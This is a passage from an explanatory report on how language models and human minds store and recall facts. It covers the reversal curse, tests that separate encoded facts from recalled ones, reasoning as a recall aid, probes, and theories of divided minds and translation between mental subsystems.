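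In the simplified model, training only from Alice to Bob leaves no useful link from Bob to Alice. It would be misleading to say that the model therefore lacks a fact, because "Bob is Alice's husband" and "Alice is Bob's wife" describe the same marriage. The model is more like a phone book sorted by name, which contains the owner of each listed number but is hard to search if you have only the number.

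### Testing facts instead of questions

A language model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact or because it failed to recall it, and an ordinary test doesn't distinguish the two. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by asking ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

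| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia passage from just before "Bobby Paterson", or answer a question placed after the same passage |
| Direct recall | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the others |
| Reverse recall | 2 | Name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with the others |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions again, each with four options |

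The model answered each question eight times. Calderon and colleagues set aside answers that they could not mark as simply right or wrong, and called the proportion of correct answers among the rest *g*. A model passed a question if *g* was above 0.5. They then defined encoding and knowledge as follows:

- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes *at least one* of the two encoding questions.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes *all four* recall questions.

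The researchers chose a lenient rule for encoding because reproducing a fact once, in a context like the one where the model learned it, is good evidence that the model has stored it. They chose a strict rule for knowledge because they thought knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question.

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which their developers call reasoning or thinking. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without this. They always tested encoding without it, since a model that reasons might work out an answer that it had not stored. In all, they graded more than four million answers from 13 models. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of the facts tested:

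| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

(The last three columns include only facts that the model encoded, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

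The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Most of their errors therefore concerned facts they had stored. Among the Gemma models, greater size mainly improved storage. The smallest failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts and the largest 23 per cent, but the largest had more than twice the share of facts that were encoded but never known.

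Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model that had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even though all the questions were equally hard. The difference between 98.1 and 72.2 for Gemini 3 Pro therefore does not measure how much harder it is to recall a fact than to complete a familiar passage, although a model that passes one question about a fact and fails another does have uneven access to that fact.

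A lenient test of storage could also count lucky guesses as stored facts, since the passages are about a hundred words long and may hint at the answer. The researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the passage. They also raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 and found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all of them. However, all the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. The strongest models may well have stored a smaller share of the facts in obscure reports or local newspapers.

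### Reversed questions and rare facts

Comparing the direct questions with the reverse ones is fairer, because there are two of each and the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

We can combine these figures with the ones in the table to estimate how often GPT-5 could go in only one direction. This is roughly what happened for every 100 facts that it encoded:

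| | Passed both reverse questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed both direct questions** | 65 | 18 |
| **Failed at least one** | 9 | 8 |

So GPT-5 resembled Jack for about 18 facts in every 100, and Tom, who has the opposite difficulty, for about 9.

When the models could choose from four options, they no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four showed little difference. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

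The first part of this conclusion goes too far. If the options include Love and Money, a model can start from that name, recall that Bobby Paterson was the bassist, and see that this fits the question, using only the forward link. Similarly, Jack could agree that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H once somebody suggested her name, because he can recall the apartment from her name. Choosing the right option is good evidence that the model has the fact, but it does not show that the model has links in both directions.

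Rare facts were also harder to recall. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Its trouble with rare facts therefore came mostly from failing to recall them. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare subjects to models not having learned the facts.

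The models did about equally well whether a question kept Wikipedia's phrasing or used more natural language. This fits giving Jack's access table a row for each direction rather than for each wording. But Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which would be the same if a model passed only the first wording for some facts and only the second for an equal number of others. So wording could still affect access to particular facts.

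When Jack can't come up with the name, he admits it. The models usually gave a wrong answer instead, since fewer than 5 per cent of their responses were incomplete, irrelevant or missing. The instruction to give only a short answer may have made them less likely to express doubt. Still, a model that completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson" and then names another bassist is in some ways more like Ellen, who uses "anarquista" correctly but agrees to a rule that contradicts her usage. We can credit the model with having stored the fact, but someone who asked it the direct question would come away with a false belief.

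### Reasoning as a way to remember

Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without reasoning.

This is surprising, because the questions don't seem to require any reasoning. Consider the question of where the band Oasis played its first gig, to which the answer is the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Calderon and colleagues discuss several ways in which writing more before answering might help:

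- The model's answers might become more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right.
- The model might work the answer out. It could remember that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there, and put these together.
- The model might remind itself. Writing about the band's early days could supply some of the context in which it learned the fact, and so bring the name of the club to mind.

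More variety cannot be the main explanation for the improvement in models trained to reason, because they became more consistent as well as more accurate. It may explain the results for the Gemma models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. When they reasoned, they were more likely to get at least one answer right, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

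It is harder to tell whether reasoning helps a model infer the answer or recall it. Reasoning recovered fewer than 20 per cent of the facts that the models had not encoded, as we would expect if it mainly helps them recall stored facts. But a model that has not stored where Oasis first played may also lack the related facts it would need to work that out, so inference could fail too. The researchers accept this, but favour recall because their questions ask for single facts that do not need a chain of inferences. This seems right for most of the questions, though a model could do some of both in one answer.

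Calderon and colleagues compare these cases with having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which a person often recovers by thinking of related things. The comparison fits the behaviour, and Jack might also remember his neighbour's name if he thought about the last time they met. A model's access table, like Jack's, should therefore have separate rows for answering at once and for answering after some thought. But a person whose memory fails usually notices and tries to remember, while a model that has produced a wrong answer may have no sign that it needed to reason. The strongest models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only by reasoning, but reasoning about every question would take a lot of computation.

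Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Giordano and Razniewski ran their own tests in September and October 2026, but they counted the facts that models produced about a topic, which doesn't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it left out. When they required models to use a standard set of categories, the models made fewer unsupported claims but also left out more of the facts in the reference texts. Because the form of the request affects which facts a model includes, a fact's absence from the output is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

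### Information that only a probe can read

A model may contain some information about the right answer even though it hardly ever gives that answer. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, which also introduced the "knowledge degree". They ranked possible answers both by the probabilities the model gave them and by the output of a probe, a small separate program trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. If the probe ranks the answers better than the model's own probabilities do, the difference is hidden knowledge. In some cases the probe picked out a right answer that the model almost never produced.

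Before concluding from a probe that a model knows an answer, we should check that the information comes from the model, since a powerful enough probe might learn to recognise right answers by itself. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a control for this in an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing it the board or the rules. A probe could then read from the model's internal activity whether almost any square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as about 2 per cent. The same kind of probe failed on a model with random weights, so the information must have come from what the first model had learned.

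Freeborn also distinguishes between information that someone can read from a system and information that the system uses. To test whether the Othello model used its information about the board, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe read a different board, but kept the list of moves it was given the same. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using this information to choose moves.

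A probe's ranking of answers can show that a model contains information, but not that the model can use it. If knowledge requires both, the ranking is not enough to establish knowledge. Similarly, a computer that scans an ordinary phone book and sorts it by number can quickly find a name from a number, but this doesn't help a person who has only the book. The evidence that D.F. had access to the slot's angle likewise came from the movement of her hand, not from anything a scanner might read in her brain.

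The researchers also have to give the probe each candidate answer, so its task is closer to recognising a name than recalling one. Lucille got credit for recognising "Gretl" because she did it herself. We would have the same reason to credit a model that recognised the right answer in a list. If only the probe recognises it, we have to ask whether the model ever uses what the probe detects.

Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that a model can often recall facts that seem to be reachable only with a probe. It may just need the right context, such as the training passage in which the fact first appeared. One could test this by giving the model the original passages to complete for each answer that only the probe found. If the model completed a passage correctly, its access table for that fact would have at least one row in which the fact was available.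 For the rest, if no prompt ever led the model to use the answer, it would be better to say that researchers can learn the answer from the model than that the model knows it.

### Whether "know" applies to models at all

Researchers who say that a model knows a fact may mean different things by it. Fierro and colleagues adapt five definitions of knowledge to language models. Two are the definitions that led to opposite conclusions about the platypus. The others are that knowledge is justified true belief, Timothy Williamson's view that it is a basic state rather than belief with something added, and Linda Zagzebski's view that it has to come from intellectual virtue. They argue that research on language models has often used the word "knowledge" without settling on any of these definitions.

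The justification requirement raises the most practical difficulty. If a belief only has to come from a reliable process, a model could be justified in believing facts it learned from many accurate texts. If the believer must be able to give reasons, it is less clear whether a model qualifies, because it can give a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer. People do this too, but we can usually ask them where they learned something. Jack can say that Beatrice told him her apartment number, whereas a model has no record of which passages changed its weights.

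Others object to saying that these systems know or understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which put together likely sequences of words without grasping what the words mean. Critics also compare them to an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It has a sensible reply stored for every possible conversation, so it can talk as well as a person despite having no intelligence. If language models worked like this, their uneven answers would not be puzzling, because they would have the right reply stored for only some questions.

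But some models can do more than repeat what they have stored. Zhu and colleagues' models applied the relation between fathers and sons to names that were not in their training data. Freeborn trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data contained 60 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon got these right but failed on the others, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After much more training, it also became almost perfect on the pairs left out of training, which memorisation would not explain.

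Critics can reply that a model can follow a rule without knowing what words are about. It might relate "father" to "son" correctly without any idea of what a father is. Freeborn leaves this open, but argues that people on both sides have confused two separate questions, whether language models understand human language and whether this gives them any understanding of the world. His own examples are networks for geometry, planetary orbits, arithmetic and Othello, where it is clearer what there is to understand.

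Freeborn says a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the thing, has a stable connection to it, and supports reliable predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks neural networks often have some of it, but usually as many local patterns that each work for certain cases and do not combine into a few general principles. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

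One of his examples is a network that learns to predict where Mars will appear in the sky on a given date. It fits the observed positions well by drawing a curve through them, but nothing in it represents an orbit, so what it learns about one stretch of dates may have little to do with what it learns about another. Another version has Kepler's assumptions about orbits built in and has to find only a few numbers, such as the length of Mars's year. It derives all its predictions from one ellipse, so evidence about one part of the orbit bears on the rest.

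The reversal curse seems to fit this description. If a model has to learn separately that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob's wife is Alice, it is treating one marriage as two unrelated patterns. But fractured understanding does not imply a lack of knowledge. A pupil can know the dates of twenty battles without seeing how any led to another, and the bushfire experts knew a lot about fires even though they divided that knowledge by the fire's purpose. Freeborn's hypothesis is more useful for explaining why a model's access to facts might be patchy than for deciding whether it knows them.

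Someone may hold that knowing requires believing, and that only a conscious being can believe anything. On this view, GPT-5 knows none of the 2,150 facts. Its developers would still want to know whether it got a question about Bobby Paterson wrong because it had never stored the fact or because it had failed to recall it. More training text might help in the first case, and time to reason in the second. Elga and Rayo's tables can record this difference whether or not what the model stores counts as knowledge.

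## Why information in one part of a mind does not reach the others

When the television went dark, Egan's friend realised that the power was off but went upstairs to use the computer anyway. Egan suggests that this information may have reached the part of the friend's mind that held "without power, the television won't work", but not the part that held "without power, the computer won't work". If so, the friend did not conclude that the computer wouldn't work because the fact and the rule about computers were in separate parts of the mind.

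### What the parts know together

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, calls such a conclusion distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by pooling what they know, even if none of them knows it alone. In an example from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to the wires in a computer, so we can apply the term to parts of a mind without supposing that the parts think.

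The formal definition uses possible worlds. A member of a group knows whatever is true in every world that its information leaves open. To pool the members' information, we eliminate each world that at least one member can rule out. The group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in all the worlds that remain. In the friend's case, there are four kinds of world to consider:

| World | Open for the part that knows the power is off | Open for the part that knows the computer needs power | Open after pooling |
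|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power off, computer dead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Power off, computer working | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Power on, computer dead | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Power on, computer working | No | Yes | No |

Neither part can conclude that the computer is dead, because the first can't rule out world 2 and the second can't rule out world 4. Pooling their information leaves only world 1, so the two parts have distributed knowledge that the computer is dead.

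Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call distributed knowledge hypothetical, because a group's members could learn the fact but may never do so. They compare 12 definitions, which differ in how members share information and whether every member or only one must learn the result. On the most common definition, any way of combining information counts, including merging two databases. On a stricter one, members can contribute only what they can state in a common language.

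These definitions could give different results for D.F., the patient who can post a card through a slot but can't report the slot's angle. Suppose the system that guides her hand registers that the slot is upright, but only in a form that controls movement. This system and the one that produces her speech then have distributed knowledge that the slot is upright if any kind of pooling counts, but not if they can share only what they can put into words.

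Pooling information can also make some of it out of date. "The power is off, and the part that plans doesn't know it" may be distributed knowledge, but it becomes false once that part learns the power is off. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore take distributed knowledge to be what the members could discover *was* true before they shared anything.

### What the whole mind knows

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, modelled one person as a "society of minds", each with its own beliefs. The later book develops this model. One of its examples is a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in much higher spending in another. Fagin and colleagues count a person as knowing something if at least one frame of mind knows it. Among the alternatives they mention are requiring every frame of mind to know it and pooling what they all know. Applied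 to the friend, these three rules give the following results:

| Rule for the whole mind | Knows the power is off | Knows the computer needs power | Knows the computer won't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one part knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every part knows | No | No | No |
| The parts know it between them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rules resemble the one-context and every-context rules, and the second is again far too strict.

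There is a good case for saying that the whole knows a fact when one part holds it. If a company's billing department has a customer's new address, the company knows the address, and the customer can fairly complain when the delivery department sends a parcel to the old one. Similarly, it is natural to say the friend knew computers need power, even while walking upstairs.

But we don't always credit the whole mind with knowing what one part represents. To understand a sentence, a listener's brain probably represents its sounds, words and grammar before it works out the meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), only the meaning is available to consciousness. Part of a child's mind may therefore represent "the dog" as the subject of "the dog barked", but we wouldn't normally say that the child knows this. The child can use it for little besides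 understanding the sentence, whereas the friend could normally use the fact about computers in many ways. So whether we should credit the whole mind with knowing something seems to depend on how widely it can use what the part represents.

Crediting the whole with a conclusion that no part has drawn is harder to justify. If one detective knows that the thief had a key and another knows that only the gardener had one, the police still don't know who the thief is until the two share what they know. The pooling rule also brings back logical omniscience, because a group has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from what its members know. It seems best to say that the friend knew that the power was off and that the computer needed power, but did not yet know that the computer wouldn't work. This also explains why the friend was embarrassed, since the missing step was so easy.

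The pooling rule works even less well for beliefs, which can be false. Lewis's two fragments about Princeton had no possible world in common, so pooling them leaves none. Every statement is then vacuously true in all remaining worlds, a result Lewis avoided by dividing his beliefs. This problem doesn't arise for knowledge, because true information never rules out the actual world.

All three rules depend on there being one mind to credit. Egan points out that if a mind were divided enough, it might be better to say that the body had two thinkers, perhaps one by day and another by night. It is hard to say how much division this would take, as the dispute over split-brain patients suggests.

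### Parts that use different languages

It might seem that a mind would work best if every part could read what the others contain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this was impractical. Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, described a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is a society of very simple "agents". Groups of these agents form "agencies", which are roughly what this report calls subsystems. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky explained why the agencies would have so little direct contact:

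1. Each agency works best with its own way of representing information. A way of representing shapes, for example, may be useless for representing grammar.
2. Agencies with different representations can't understand one another, so there is little point in connecting one to the inside of another.
3. Each agency must instead learn to "exploit" others. It learns to use their effects without knowing how they produce them.
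4. Other agencies have to manage these specialists, or they will conflict over limited resources.
5. The details would overwhelm the managers, so they work only with summaries that the specialists prepare.

The same argument applies inside each agency, so Minsky expected most direct connections to be between neighbouring levels. Linking every agent directly to every other would also take too many connections. For 1,000 agents, it would take 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500, and ten times as many agents would need about a hundred times as many.

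Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1987) shows how an agency might work without explicit messages. In the section *Communication Among Agents*, an agent called Get helps to put an apple in a pail. It only turns on two other agents, Find and Grasp, at the right time, and does not hold the apple or understand a request for one. The agent that looks for the apple needs information about what apples look like, and the one that moves the arm needs this apple's location, but neither has to receive this information from Get. Minsky compares this to the way people say "grasp it" without repeating what "it" is.

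So a manager can use a specialist's result without having the information that produced it. This would help to explain why a cyclist can decide to turn right but can't say how their hands do it. In *Internal Communication*, another section of the book, Minsky suggests that this is why people can't describe how they balance on a bicycle or recall a fact. The words they use for their goals are not the signals that control these processes. He thinks the parts of the mind that learned such skills before the person could speak are especially hard to describe.

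Minsky argues that the smaller two languages are, the harder it is to translate between them, because they have too few meanings in common. A French word may have several meanings, but a translator can usually find an English word that shares one of them. If one agent can signal only "tighten the grip" or "loosen the grip", and another only "louder" or "softer", the second agent has no signal that means "tighten".

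This is convincing when both languages are small and concern different things, but less so when only one is small. An English speaker can describe what a thermostat's two signals do, although the thermostat couldn't represent much of what the speaker says. Minsky could reply that the speaker learned this by watching the heating go on and off, and could not have learned it from the signals alone. That seems right, but it suggests that one agency might come to understand another if it could observe enough of the other's effects.

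Some ways of combining information also hide where it came from. If a system adds up the evidence for a decision and passes on only the total, other systems cannot determine whether a total of 8 came from 5 and 3 or from 7 and 1. Minsky thought this made it hard for other systems to use anything in a network of weighted connections except its effects. He also expected that a single, highly connected network would have more and more trouble learning different kinds of tasks as it grew. That prediction has not held up well, since large language models can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems with one network.

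Minsky presented much of his account as conjecture. People can associate almost any two ideas, which seems to contradict his claim that most agents can't communicate. He replied that these associations are often strangely indirect and pass through seemingly arbitrary images. Even if he is right, a difference in language can't explain every failure to share information. Jack can say "The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden" once he hears her name, so he needs no translation to answer the other question. The friend could also have stated both facts about the power in plain English.

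### Parts closed to outside information

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a different kind of barrier, informational encapsulation, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mental system is encapsulated to the extent that it can't draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while processing its input. Fodor considered this the most important feature of a "module", a specialised system such as those for perceiving colour or analysing sentences. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, distinguishes encapsulation from domain specificity, which limits the inputs a system can process.

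The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. The lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them with a ruler. The viewer knows they are equal and can use this fact to answer questions or cut two pieces of string, but knowing it doesn't change how the lines look.

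An encapsulated system can be fast because it has less information to search. People can repeat speech as they hear it with a delay of only about a quarter of a second, or roughly one syllable. They would presumably be slower if the language system had to search everything they knew before identifying each sound.

A module may also restrict what information gets out. For example, a listener can report the meaning of a sentence but not the steps that led to it. This restriction is separate from the one on what gets in. Fodor thought the visual system might deliver its results in ordinary concepts such as "dog" and "chair", which the rest of the mind could use. So even if two systems share concepts, information may pass between them in only one direction.

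Jesse Prinz objects that perceptual systems do use information from elsewhere. In the McGurk effect, people who are played the sound "ba" while watching a speaker say "ga" report hearing "da". A defender of Fodor can say that a single, encapsulated speech system uses both the sound and the sight of the lips. In the double flash illusion, people who are shown one flash and played two beeps report seeing two flashes. The same reply doesn't work well here, because it is hard to think of one specialised system that would handle both flashes and beeps.

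Other evidence suggests that understanding can affect hearing. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word in "The _eel is on the axle", people hear "wheel". In "The _eel is on the orange", they hear "peel". A list of English words inside the language system would not be enough to explain this, because both words are on the list, so the listener must also use the rest of the sentence.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, object to the standard example. In a study published in 1966, Western adults were more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. How the visual system works may therefore depend on what a person saw while growing up. But McCauley and Henrich accept that this doesn't show that an adult's beliefs, such as a belief formed by measuring the lines with a ruler, can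 change how the lines look at the time.

These objections make complete encapsulation implausible, but Fodor allowed modules to be encapsulated to a degree. A partial barrier can still explain why a particular fact fails to reach a particular process, but it probably doesn't explain what happened to Jack or the friend, because Fodor held that the systems for forming beliefs and making decisions are not modular. These systems may be able to use information from anywhere in the mind and still fail to find what they need.

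### The cost of sharing a part

Connecting the parts of a mind more closely can also do harm. Minsky thought that too much interaction between parts leads to confusion, and too much "insulation", his word for barriers between them, leads to incoherence. He illustrated the first problem with an imaginary animal in which a new gene makes a substance S that is vital to both the heart and the brain. At first this is an advantage, because one gene does two jobs. But later changes to S that help one organ will probably harm the other, so neither can improve.

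A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that S has some chemical property *x*, that the heart works best when *x* is 2, and that the brain works best when *x* is 6. Let the harm to each organ be the square of the distance from its best value. The total harm is then

> (*x* − 2)² + (*x* − 6)² = 2(*x* − 4)² + 8.

This is lowest at *x* = 4, where each organ suffers a harm of 4. If a mutation moves *x* to 5, the harm to the brain falls to 1 but the harm to the heart rises to 9, so the animal is worse off. Evolution therefore keeps *x* at 4, although neither organ is at its best there. But if the animal's descendants acquire a second copy of the gene, one copy can move towards 2 and the other towards 6, and the harm to both organs can fall to zero.

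Minsky applied this to learning. Suppose a person learns a concept in one setting and then uses it in another. If the concept keeps changing to suit the second setting, it may work less well in the first. For example, a tennis player who takes up badminton may get worse at tennis if she uses the same stroke for both and keeps adjusting it, since badminton requires much more wrist movement.

She could avoid it by learning two separate strokes, but then an improvement to one might not carry over to the other. Minsky warned that if a mind makes too many copies and each learns different things, it will split into "incoherent accumulations of non-shareable information". The bushfire experts may have something like this problem, since the knowledge of wind they use when fighting a fire doesn't correct their mistakes about a back-burn.

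Minsky's compromise was what programmers call a virtual copy. It stores only its differences from the original and uses the original for everything else. The badminton stroke would then be "the tennis stroke, but with more wrist", and a general improvement to the tennis stroke would carry over to it automatically. This is fairly easy to do in an ordinary computer program, but Minsky wrote in 1988 that researchers knew very little about how to do it in a network. A virtual copy also brings back some of the original risk, because a change that helps only tennis would spread to badminton unless something marked it as an exception.

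### Limiting the damage from mistakes

Limited processing power is another reason to keep information apart. Someone driving around Baltimore is better off not calling up everything he knows about the streets of New Brunswick, as long as he can recall it when he goes there. Egan argues in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that even a mind with unlimited processing power could have a reason to be divided. If a mind can't help forming some beliefs unreliably, barriers can keep them from affecting everything else it believes and does.

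Suppose that looking at the Müller-Lyer lines always makes people believe that the lines are unequal, whatever else they know. A person with a fully unified mind could use this belief in any inference. If they measured the lines with a ruler and found them equal, the belief would imply that the ruler was faulty, which would cast doubt on everything else they had measured with it. The belief would do much less harm if it guided only quick judgements by eye.

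Egan's argument is about minds that can't give up the belief about the lines, because perception keeps producing it. A mind that could give it up would sensibly do so instead of distrusting the ruler. Whether human minds are like this is disputed. Quilty-Dunn's *Believing in Perceiving* describes an old theory, associated with the philosopher Thomas Reid, that perceptual experience includes full beliefs. Illusions like this one seem to refute it, because the viewer believes that the lines are equal. A fragmentationist could answer that the viewer has both beliefs in different parts of the mind, but few people would say they believed the lines were unequal.

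Egan's general point holds without this illusion. Suppose the evidence strongly supports a claim. One person disbelieves it in every context, while another believes it in some contexts and suspends judgement in others. The second person is more divided but responds better to the evidence. So unity is not always an improvement, although someone who believed the claim in every context would do better than either.

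A barrier can also protect a mistake from correction. If Juliet's quick judgements about students are separate from her considered opinions, the separation may keep her bias out of her arguments about equality, but it also keeps the evidence she has studied from changing how intelligent a black student seems to her on the first day of term.

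## What sharing and translation would require

Two parts of a mind may be unable to share a fact even if no barrier separates them. The part that receives the fact must also be able to use it, which may require translating it into a different format.

Suppose Maya knows how to walk from the station to the library as a list of instructions. She leaves the station facing north and walks 300 metres to the church, turns right and walks 400 metres to the bakery, then turns right again and walks 300 metres to the library. One day she notices a footpath that runs due east from the station, and wonders if it would be quicker. Her list doesn't mention the footpath, so what she needs is a map. We can work one out by keeping track of where she is and which way she is walking:

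| Place | Direction walked to get there | Metres east of the station | Metres north of the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | – | 0 | 0 |
| Church | North | 0 | 300 |
| Bakery | East | 400 | 300 |
| Library | South | 400 | 0 |

The library is 400 metres due east of the station. If the footpath goes that far, it will save her 600 metres.

### Five conditions

If one subsystem of Maya's mind stores routes and another uses maps, they can share what she knows about the library only under certain conditions. The list below is this report's own analysis, though the second and third conditions closely resemble ideas in published work.

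1. **The receiving subsystem must be able to express the content.** A map can show that the library is east of the station, but it may have no way to show that the footpath is unsafe after dark. The list must also contain enough information. If it left out the distances, nobody could work out from it how far away the library is.
2. **The two subsystems must pick out the same things.** If the town has two churches and the map marks the wrong one as the first turning, the map will be wrong even though every instruction on the list is right.
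3. **What follows in one format must still follow in the other.** Suppose a translator turns every "right" into "east". This works at the church, where Maya is facing north. But at the bakery she is already facing east, so a right turn takes her south. The faulty map would put the library 700 metres east and 300 metres north of the station, about 760 metres away in a straight line.
4. **The right item must come to hand when Maya needs it.** A perfect map is no help at the station if she thinks of it only when somebody asks her to draw the town.
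5. **A correction in one place must reach the other.** If she finds out that the bakery is really 600 metres from the church, the library should move to 600 metres from the station on her map as well.

*Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject* (Shanahan, 2005) sets a requirement much like the second, that a message between parts of the brain must identify what it is about. The third requirement draws partly on *The skill of translating thought into action* (Christensen, 2020), which describes a format as a system of rules that respects a certain kind of content. So a translator has to respect the same content under two sets of rules.

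A mind can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Jack, who needs a cue to recall his neighbour's name, has trouble only with the fourth. The bushfire experts, whose predictions depend on a fire's purpose, seem to fail the fifth.

### Four ways to connect subsystems

The simplest arrangement is copying, in which every subsystem that needs a fact stores it separately in its own format. Maya could learn both the list and the map. She would then need no translator, but she would have to learn each new route twice and correct each mistake twice.

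A second possibility is to have separate translators for each pair of subsystems. Each of *n* subsystems must be able to send to the *n* − 1 others, so this takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way translators. A third is a common code, where each subsystem needs one translator into the code and one out of it, or 2*n* in all. Both arrangements need six translators for three subsystems, but the common code needs fewer for four or more. For ten subsystems, the totals are 90 for pairwise translation and 20 for a common code, and an eleventh subsystem would add 20 to the first total and two to the second.

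This comparison assumes that every subsystem communicates directly with every other. Minsky expected most direct connections to be between neighbours, and ten subsystems in a chain would need only 18 one-way translators. But a message from one end to the other would pass through nine of them, and each could introduce a mistake.

A mind could learn associations without translating anything. If Maya has often walked a route and also seen it on a map, each could remind her of the other. This requires little learning if she uses only a few routes. But if she can go left, right or straight on at each of ten junctions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, and she would need a separate association for each. A mind that translates could handle any of them by applying one rule at each junction.

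| Arrangement | What ten subsystems need | Can it handle a new route? | Does a correction reach the other subsystems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A copy of each fact wherever it may be needed | Only once each subsystem has learned it | Only if something updates every copy |
| Pairwise translators | 90 one-way translators | Yes | Yes, if the translator runs again |
| Common code | 20 one-way translators | Yes, if the code can express it | Yes, if the translators run again |
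| Learned association | A link for each pair of matching items | No | Only if the mind learns a new link |

A translator that runs once and stores the result has made a copy. If Maya worked out her map last year and has relied on it ever since, it will still show the library 400 metres away after she has corrected the list.

### What a common code loses

Translating a fact into a common code loses any detail the code can't express. If Maya's subsystems could exchange only sentences such as "The library is a short walk east of the station", distances of 380 and 420 metres would produce the same sentence, and no later translation could recover the difference.

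A code may also be too small to carry everything at once. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) propose connecting several neural networks through a shared space. Each network represents its own subject, such as images or speech, as a long list of numbers. The shared space would hold about as many numbers as one network uses, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all the networks use together. VanRullen and Kanai see this bottleneck as an advantage because it forces the system to select what is relevant at the moment. However, something it leaves out may matter later.

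An experiment by George Sperling shows what such a limit could look like in people. He briefly showed them three rows of four characters. Once the display had gone, he told them which row to report. On average they got 3.3 of the four right, whichever row he chose, so they must have had about ten of the twelve available when the display disappeared. But when he asked for all twelve, they reported only about 4.5 correctly. Shanahan suggests that a detailed image remains in a short-term store and fades before people can report most of it.

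VanRullen and Kanai suggest training the translators mainly by "cycle consistency", which means that translating something into another format and back should return the original. This doesn't require matching pairs, such as a route and its map. But a translator can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose one translator draws Maya's map as a mirror image, and the other reverses left and right again on the way back. Her list will return unchanged, and every distance on the map will be correct, but the library will be west of the station instead of east. A single matching pair, such as one route that she has also seen on a correct map, would reveal the mistake. VanRullen and Kanai also recommend using matching pairs where they exist.

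### Broadcasting

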